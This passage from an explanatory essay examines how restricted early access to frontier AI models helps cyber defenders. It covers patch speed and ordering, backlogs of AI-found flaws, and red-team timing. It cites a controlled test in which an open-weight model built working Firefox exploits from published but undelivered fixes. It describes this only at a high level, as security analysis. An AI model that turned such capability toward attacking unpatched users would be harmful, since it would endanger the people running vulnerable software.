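The extra three months cut the faster company's open weaknesses by two-thirds, but the slower company's by only about a quarter. A delay therefore helps organisations most when they already fix weaknesses quickly.

Even the faster company is not safe, because an attacker needs only one way in. If it starts with 20 weaknesses and each has an 8.2% chance of still being open after seven months, the chance that at least one remains is about 82% (1 − 0.918²⁰), assuming the repairs are independent. The order of repairs therefore matters as much as their speed, and the company should start with the weaknesses that lead to payments or customer records.

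Repairs are slow partly because models find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. OpenAI says its project for open-source software has produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, and that maintainers have accepted 458 of the patches, or about one for every four findings. Some findings may be false or still waiting for review, but a stronger model won't do much for defenders who already have more findings than they can handle.

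A fix also has to reach users before attackers can learn from it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, ran a controlled test of whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, which shows that a published fix can help attackers find the flaw. Defenders who use early access to find hundreds of flaws but deliver the fixes slowly could lose much of their advantage.

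The delay is also more useful when the defender makes widely used software. A browser developer can repair a flaw once for hundreds of millions of people, so giving that developer early access protects many organisations that will never qualify for a restricted model. It doesn't help a hospital whose old server no longer receives updates from its manufacturer. The wide reach of such repairs supports Anthropic's decision to begin with companies that maintain critical software, even though the decision favoured large firms.

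The lead was already under strain by autumn. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" and reports that security responders were struggling to keep up. Lambert suggests this strain may be a sign that the system was working, because more people were finding and repairing flaws. It could also be a sign of trouble, since every disclosure starts a race between repair and attack.

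Unlike other defenders, a red team with a restricted model can show a client roughly what criminals will be able to do with a downloadable one in six months, while the client still has time to prepare. But a CBEST test takes nine to 12 months on average. If an insurer starts one on the day a new model appears, open-weight models will probably have caught up before the test ends. The insurer could fix the most serious weaknesses as the testers find them, though sudden fixes might alert its security team to the test.
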